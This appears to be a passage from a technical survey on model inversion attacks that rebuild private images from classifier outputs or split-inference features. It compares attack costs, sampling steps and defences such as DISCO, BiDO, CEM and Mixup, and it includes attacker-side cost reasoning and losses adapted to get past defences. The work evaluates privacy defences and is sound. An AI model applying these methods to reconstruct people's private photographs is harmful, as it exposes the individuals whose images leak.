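The number of iterations is also a poor guide to how much computation a search needs. DRAG uses a fifth as many iterations as the pixel search but takes nearly five times as long, because each DRAG iteration runs Stable Diffusion and its decoder and then backpropagates through both. A DRAG iteration takes about 0.49 seconds, compared with 0.02 for the pixel search. The white-box search in *Unlocking Visual Secrets* runs the diffusion model 30,000 times per image, compared with 4,000 for DRAG.

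DRAG++ shortens the search for each image by first training an inverse network for 100,000 iterations on batches of 256 images. The search then needs about 1,200 iterations per image, which should take roughly ten minutes at DRAG's speed.

### Fewer sampling steps

A trained flow model lets the attacker choose the number of sampling steps for each image. The table shows how this choice affects LPIPS (lower is better) on ConvNeXt features in Perera and colleagues' tests.

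| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | Training, A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 103 |
| Perera and colleagues | 0.421 | 0.216 | 0.171 | 56 |
| The same with reflow | 0.184 | 0.179 | – | 111 |

Perera and colleagues' model produces a blurry image after one sampling step. More steps sharpen it, but most of the improvement comes early. The LPIPS at ten steps is within 0.001 of the LPIPS at 20, so an attacker can halve the sampling time with almost no loss of quality. FIA-Flow's images are already sharp after one step, and their LPIPS is best at about five.

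The best number of steps also depends on the measure. In FIA-Flow's original tests on ResNet-50's deepest stage, going from one step to five lowered the PSNR from 20.31 to 19.61 decibels and barely changed recognition. But the share of reconstructions that GPT-4o-mini described in the same way as the original images rose from 18.0% to 37.3%. Ten steps raised it only to 38.3%.

Reflow trains a second flow model on the start and end points of the first, so that one step is enough. For example, suppose a single latent value is equally likely to be 1 or −1 given the features. During ordinary training, a starting point of 0.1 is paired with 1 about as often as with −1, so one full step from it leads to the average, 0. But when the trained model follows its path in small steps, it carries 0.1 to 1 and −0.1 to −1. In these new pairs each starting point has only one end point, so the second model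 can learn to move from 0.1 straight to 1.

Perera and colleagues used reflow to cut the one-step LPIPS from 0.421 to 0.184, but generating the new pairs and training a second velocity network brought the total training time to 111 hours. The PSNR fell from 21.87 to 20.86 decibels, as expected when a sharp sample replaces an average. The retrained model has a better LPIPS and FID than one-step FIA-Flow, but the features of its images are slightly further from the intercepted ones (a cosine distance of 0.060 against 0.054).

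Reflow saves time overall only for very large collections of images. If one network evaluation takes 0.05 seconds, using one step instead of 20 saves 0.95 seconds per image, so making up for the additional 55 hours of training takes about 208,000 images. A camera that sends one frame per second produces that many in about two and a half days. For a few thousand stolen photographs, 20 steps with the original model would take less total time and give a better LPIPS.

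### Costs outside the totals

The 56 hours exclude the training of Stable Diffusion, which someone else had already done. Reusing a public model saves this computation only if the model suits the private images. Perera and colleagues trained and tested only on ImageNet photographs and left specialised domains to future work. An attacker targeting medical scans may have to train a generator from scratch, as Li and colleagues did for chest X-rays.

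A poorly matched generator or set of auxiliary images reduces reconstruction quality rather than making the attack slower. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* attacked a classifier of CelebA faces, first with a GAN trained on other CelebA faces and then with one trained on FFHQ. Switching to FFHQ lowered the PSNR by 1.2 decibels at the shallowest split point, 2.5 at the middle one and 2.9 at the deepest, where the squared error nearly doubled. The drop grows with depth because the generator has to supply more of the image. Further training on FFHQ wouldn't close this gap, so the attacker would need more suitable images.

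An attacker must also retrain an inverse network whenever the target changes, because it learns to reconstruct images from the features of one layer in one network. Perera and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their five target networks, which would take 280 hours at 56 hours each. They also retrained every method when they compressed the features. DRAG needs no new training when the target changes, as long as the attacker has the new parameters. The break-even point therefore applies to each version of the target model. If the owner updates the device's layers every month, an attacker who intercepts only 50 images a month could spend more computing time on training than it saves.

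Face embeddings are an exception. To attack another face recogniser, an attacker can keep the generator and replace only a small converter, as Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did with Arc2Face. This requires little more than running a few hundred photographs through the new recogniser.

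## How defences perform against generative inversion

A defence against inversion has to make a model's responses less revealing while keeping its predictions accurate. In split inference, the device can add noise to the features or delete some of them before sending them to the server. The owner of a classifier can train it so that its features depend less on the input, or can make it return less detailed outputs. Training with differential privacy protects the training images but not the photographs that users submit later.

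How well coarser outputs seem to protect training data depends on the attack used to test them. Against a face classifier that returned only labels, Yang and colleagues' inverse network almost always failed, while a diffusion model succeeded more than half the time. A test with the first attack alone would have suggested that the faces were fairly safe. The attack also needs to be trained on the defended responses, just as Yang and colleagues' network had to be trained on shortened lists of scores.

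### Noise and pruning in split inference

DISCO deletes channels, the separate maps that make up a network's features, when they carry sensitive information. Noise+NoPeek trains the network to reduce the statistical dependence between its inputs and its features, then adds random noise to the features.

Perera and colleagues tested DISCO on ConvNeXt with a pruning ratio of 0.4. They also compressed the features with JPEG at a very low quality setting, since devices often compress features to save bandwidth. They retrained every attack on the altered features. Each cell lists LPIPS, then a segmentation score, which measures how well a separate model finds the same objects in the reconstruction as in the original.

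| Attack | No defence | DISCO | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO | 0.648 / 11.7% | 0.735 / 4.8% | 0.736 / 3.3% |
| FIA-Align | 0.431 / 29.4% | 0.509 / 22.0% | 0.645 / 7.4% |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 0.201 / 62.7% | 0.260 / 55.0% | 0.364 / 34.2% |
| FeatInv | 0.346 / 52.7% | 0.462 / 44.0% | 0.536 / 27.5% |
| Perera and colleagues | 0.171 / 65.9% | 0.227 / 60.2% | 0.353 / 37.7% |
| *ConvNeXt's own accuracy* | *86.4%* | *84.4%* | *85.6%* |

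DISCO lowers the segmentation score by more than half against DO, but by only 9% against Perera and colleagues' method. The defended features still contained enough information to place most of the objects, but DO failed to extract it. A test with DO alone would therefore overstate DISCO's effectiveness.

DISCO removed some detail, lowering the PSNR of Perera and colleagues' method from 20.78 to 18.68 decibels, which means 62% more squared error. JPEG compression removed more, raising the squared error to 2.5 times its original level, and reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy less than half as much as DISCO did. Perera and colleagues tried only one setting of each, so DISCO might do better at another, but a defence that reduces accuracy should at least protect better than ordinary compression.

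The reconstructions from compressed features also remained realistic, with an FID of 10.28, compared with 106.17 for DO on undefended features. Someone who judged the defence by the realism of the images would therefore underestimate how much information it removed.

*What Your Features Reveal* tested Noise+NoPeek and DISCO at a shallow layer of ResNet-50, where the features determine most of the image. Recognition of FIA-Flow's reconstructions fell from 71.3% to 62.2% under Noise+NoPeek and to 59.0% under DISCO. Without the generative step, it fell from 64.3% to 38.3% and 37.4%, respectively. Testing only the weaker attack would therefore overstate the protection from Noise+NoPeek, which reduced recognition by 26 points against that attack but by 9 against the full one.

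Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini suggest a larger effect. It described 70.1% of FIA-Flow's images in the same way as the originals with no defence, but only 55.0% under Noise+NoPeek and 44.8% under DISCO. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the defended networks, so these results don't show how much accuracy was lost to the defences. It also implies, but doesn't state, that FIA-Flow trained on defended features. Oddly, the per-image search with an untrained network had a higher PSNR under DISCO (27.10 decibels) than with no defence (25.73), so small differences in PSNR in this test may mean little.

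### A limit on every inverse network

Tests show only how well particular attacks perform. Xia and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of any attack. Let d be the number of pixel values in an image x, y the response, and ξ the smallest mean squared error per pixel value that any attack can achieve on average. Then

ξ ≥ exp(2H(x | y) / d) / (2πe),

where H(x | y) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the image remains once the attacker has seen the response.

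The proof starts from the error of the average image, which is the minimum. In terms of the covariance matrix S of the images that fit y, d · ξ is the average of tr S. The remaining steps are as follows:

1. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance. Therefore H(x | y) ≤ E[½ log((2πe)ᵈ det S)].
2. The determinant of S is the product of its eigenvalues, and the trace is their sum. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so det S ≤ (tr S / d)ᵈ.
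3. The logarithm is concave, so taking the average over responses inside the logarithm can only raise the result. This gives H(x | y) ≤ (d/2) log(2πeξ), which rearranges to the bound.

Suppose the response narrows a single pixel to a range of width 0.5 and every value in that range is equally likely. The entropy is log 0.5, and the bound is 0.25 / 17.08 ≈ 0.0146. The true minimum error is the variance, 0.25 / 12 ≈ 0.0208, so the bound is correct but somewhat loose.

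The bound applies to an ordinary inverse network, a GAN, a diffusion model and a per-image search, however good the generator is and however much data or computation the attacker has. A perfect diffusion sample has twice the minimum error, so it is well above the bound even when it looks more convincing than the average image.

But the bound applies to squared error averaged over all pixels and images, not to recognition. A response could leave the background very uncertain and still reveal the face. The bound also assumes the attacker sees only y. A second response to the same photograph, or to the next frame of a video, can reduce the uncertainty and lower the bound.

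For continuous pixel values, the entropy can also be minus infinity, which makes the bound zero. This happens in the earlier two-pixel example, where the response is the exact sum of the pixels. The pairs with that sum lie on a line, which has no area, so the entropy over the plane is minus infinity even though the attacker can't tell which pair is right. The defence generally has to add noise for this kind of guarantee to be useful.

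Xia and colleagues also turned the bound into a training method, conditional entropy maximization (CEM). They assume that the features before noise form a mixture of Gaussian clusters and that the noise is Gaussian too. Under these assumptions,

H(x | y) ≥ H(x) − Σ πᵢ (−log πᵢ + ½ log(|Sᵢ + N| / |N|)),

where πᵢ is the share of features in cluster i, Sᵢ is now the covariance of that cluster, N is the covariance of the noise and |·| is the determinant. Training reduces the sum by tightening the clusters, so that the noise hides the differences within them. In one dimension with a noise variance of 0.01, reducing a cluster's variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers its logarithmic term from 2.31 to 0.35.

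H(x), the entropy of the images, is too difficult to compute. It doesn't depend on the model, so training doesn't require it, but without it nobody can calculate the error that the bound guarantees. Xia and colleagues therefore tested CEM by running two attacks, a trained decoder and a GAN-based inverse network, both with access to the defended layers and the private training images. They didn't test a diffusion attack.

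On FaceScrub, Noise+NoPeek lowered the target's accuracy from 86.69% to 82.06% and raised the decoder's mean squared error from 0.0011 to 0.0052. Adding CEM raised the error to 0.0075 and lowered accuracy to 81.96%. Part of the accuracy loss came from a narrow layer that Xia and colleagues added to every defended model, which by itself reduced accuracy to 85.12%. Even with CEM, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.784. This is far above 0.3, the threshold below which He and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable.

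### BiDO against Diff-MI

Bilateral dependency optimisation (BiDO) adds two terms to a classifier's training loss. One weakens the dependence between the input and the internal features, and the other strengthens the dependence between those features and the correct label. In a classifier that recognises employees from photographs, the features would ideally keep what identifies each employee and lose the rest of the image.

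Li and colleagues used Diff-MI to attack a VGG16 face classifier trained this way. The attack's accuracy fell from 93.47% without the defence to 81.00% with it, and its FID worsened from 23.82 to 27.58. The evaluation classifier still ranked the intended person among its top five predictions for 94.87% of the reconstructions, down from 99.20%. The PSNR against private photographs fell only slightly, from 15.64 to 15.35 decibels.

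Diff-MI trains on pseudo-labels and gradients from the model it attacks, so Li and colleagues presumably retrained it for the defended classifier, though they don't say so. They conclude that Diff-MI still produces higher-quality images than the GAN attacks, but they compare Diff-MI on the defended model with GAN attacks on the undefended one. The test therefore doesn't show whether BiDO works better against GANs or diffusion.

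Li and colleagues also do not report how much accuracy the classifier lost. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that BiDO lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152 classifiers from 96.39% to 92.54% on FaceScrub and from 91.78% to 81.82% on CelebA.

### Defences that make models falsely confident

A defence can also work by misleading the attack while leaving the private information in the model. Zhang and colleagues studied BiDO and two other defences, MIDRE and negative label smoothing. MIDRE erases random parts of the training images. Negative label smoothing trains the classifier towards targets slightly above 1 for the correct class and slightly below 0 for the others.

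All three made the classifiers more confident about faces of people outside the training set. The table gives results for the FaceScrub classifier. Confidence is the average top score on these faces, and attack accuracy is for Plug & Play Attacks, which searches over StyleGAN2's codes.

| Training | Target's accuracy | Confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.39% | 0.42 | 85.93% |
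| BiDO | 92.54% | 0.60 | 49.40% |
| MIDRE | 90.60% | 0.88 | 23.33% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 0.90 | 16.00% |
| Mixup | 94.64% | 0.27 | 10.93% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained each of the three defences at eight different strengths. Within each defence, versions that gave strangers' faces higher confidence scores were harder to attack, with correlations of −0.91 to −0.96. They attribute this to premature saturation. A search starts from a stranger's face and follows the rising score towards the target. If the classifier already gives the stranger a score near 1 for employee 417, the score can hardly rise, and the search stops at the wrong face.

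Negative label smoothing makes a classifier worse at rejecting strangers, a weakness that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known people, the model trained with it accepted 97.55% of strangers, compared with 19.44% for the ordinary model. A door camera with such a classifier might confidently identify a visitor as an employee.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues changed the confidence of trained models by dividing their logits by a temperature T. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.87 at T = 1, 0.67 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5, with the same predicted class each time. Lowering T to sharpen the ordinary model's scores reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. For a defended model, raising T from 4 to 35 increased attack accuracy from 29% to 84%.

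This is weaker evidence for premature saturation than it seems. The usual loss in Plug & Play Attacks normalises the logits, which cancels any temperature. If Zhang and colleagues used that loss here, as they did in their main tests, the temperature affected only the stages that select candidates by score, not the gradient search between them. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also undo the temperature by rescaling the logits.

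Mixup, in the last row of the table, trains the model on blends of two photographs. An image that is 70% one person and 30% another gets target scores of 0.7 and 0.3 for those two people. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight tests without making the model more confident about strangers. Softer target scores alone don't explain the low attack accuracy, because ordinary label smoothing left it at 86.27%.

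### Attacks adapted to the defence

Zhang and colleagues used the attacks' original settings throughout. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* shows how much the choice of settings can matter. It kept the target models and generator fixed but tried two other losses at ten times the learning rate.

One of the losses uses an idea from negative label smoothing. When the classifier gives the intended class a probability of 0.999, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is −0.001. With the smoothed target of about 1.05, the gradient is −0.051, roughly fifty times larger in magnitude, so the search can continue.

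The table gives results for separately trained FaceScrub classifiers, which also use ResNet-152. The last column shows the highest accuracy reached by the standard attack or either of its two adapted versions.

| Training | Target's accuracy | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
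| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |

Negative label smoothing loses most of its apparent protection under the adapted attacks, which suggests that it mainly obstructed the standard search. But on CelebA, these attacks raised attack accuracy only from 34.0% to 35.9%, so they don't defeat it everywhere.

Mixup protected much less well than in Zhang and colleagues' study. Even the standard attack reached 48.8%, compared with 10.93% in their tests. The two studies may have mixed the images with different strengths, so the 90.6% isn't a direct test of Zhang and colleagues' model, but it does show that Mixup alone doesn't reliably prevent inversion.

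The paper argues that lasting protection makes a model less adversarially robust, meaning less able to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Robust models rely on visible features that a generator can also reproduce. A formula based on each model's accuracy with and without misleading changes was fitted to ordinary models and three defences. It predicted leakage from other models better once the attacks were adapted. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, rose from 0.598 to 0.655, and to 0.740 when a more robust classifier also scored the reconstructions. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't rule out a defence that avoids the trade-off.

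### Do these results apply to diffusion attacks?

Both 2026 studies used only white-box searches over a GAN's codes, so neither tests how the defences perform against diffusion models. False confidence might do less to stop a diffusion model trained on pseudo-labels, since that attack doesn't follow the classifier's gradient. Changing the temperature would leave every pseudo-label the same. BiDO and Mixup also change which strangers the classifier assigns to each person, which could make the labels more or less informative. In Diff-MI, false confidence might weaken only the later stages, which do use the classifier's gradient.

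*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for split inference that includes a diffusion attacker in its training. The device divides the features into shares (three by default), scrambles them by mixing channels, adding noise and rearranging patches, and sends each share to a different server. It then combines the servers' partial results into a prediction.

In the hardened version, a conditional diffusion model learns to reconstruct the image from each share. The defence then trains against these fixed attackers, keeping its predictions accurate while minimising the average of SSIM − MSE over their reconstructions. The two stages alternate, so the attackers can adapt to each change in the defence. Liu and colleagues report that the hardened defence withstands diffusion attacks trained on images from the private distribution.

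Training against particular attackers can still produce features that those attackers can't invert but others can. The most useful test is therefore to train a stronger diffusion model from scratch on the finished defence's shares and attack with it. The method also depends on the servers not pooling what they receive. Together, the shares contain enough information for an accurate prediction, and they may also allow a much better reconstruction than any single share does.
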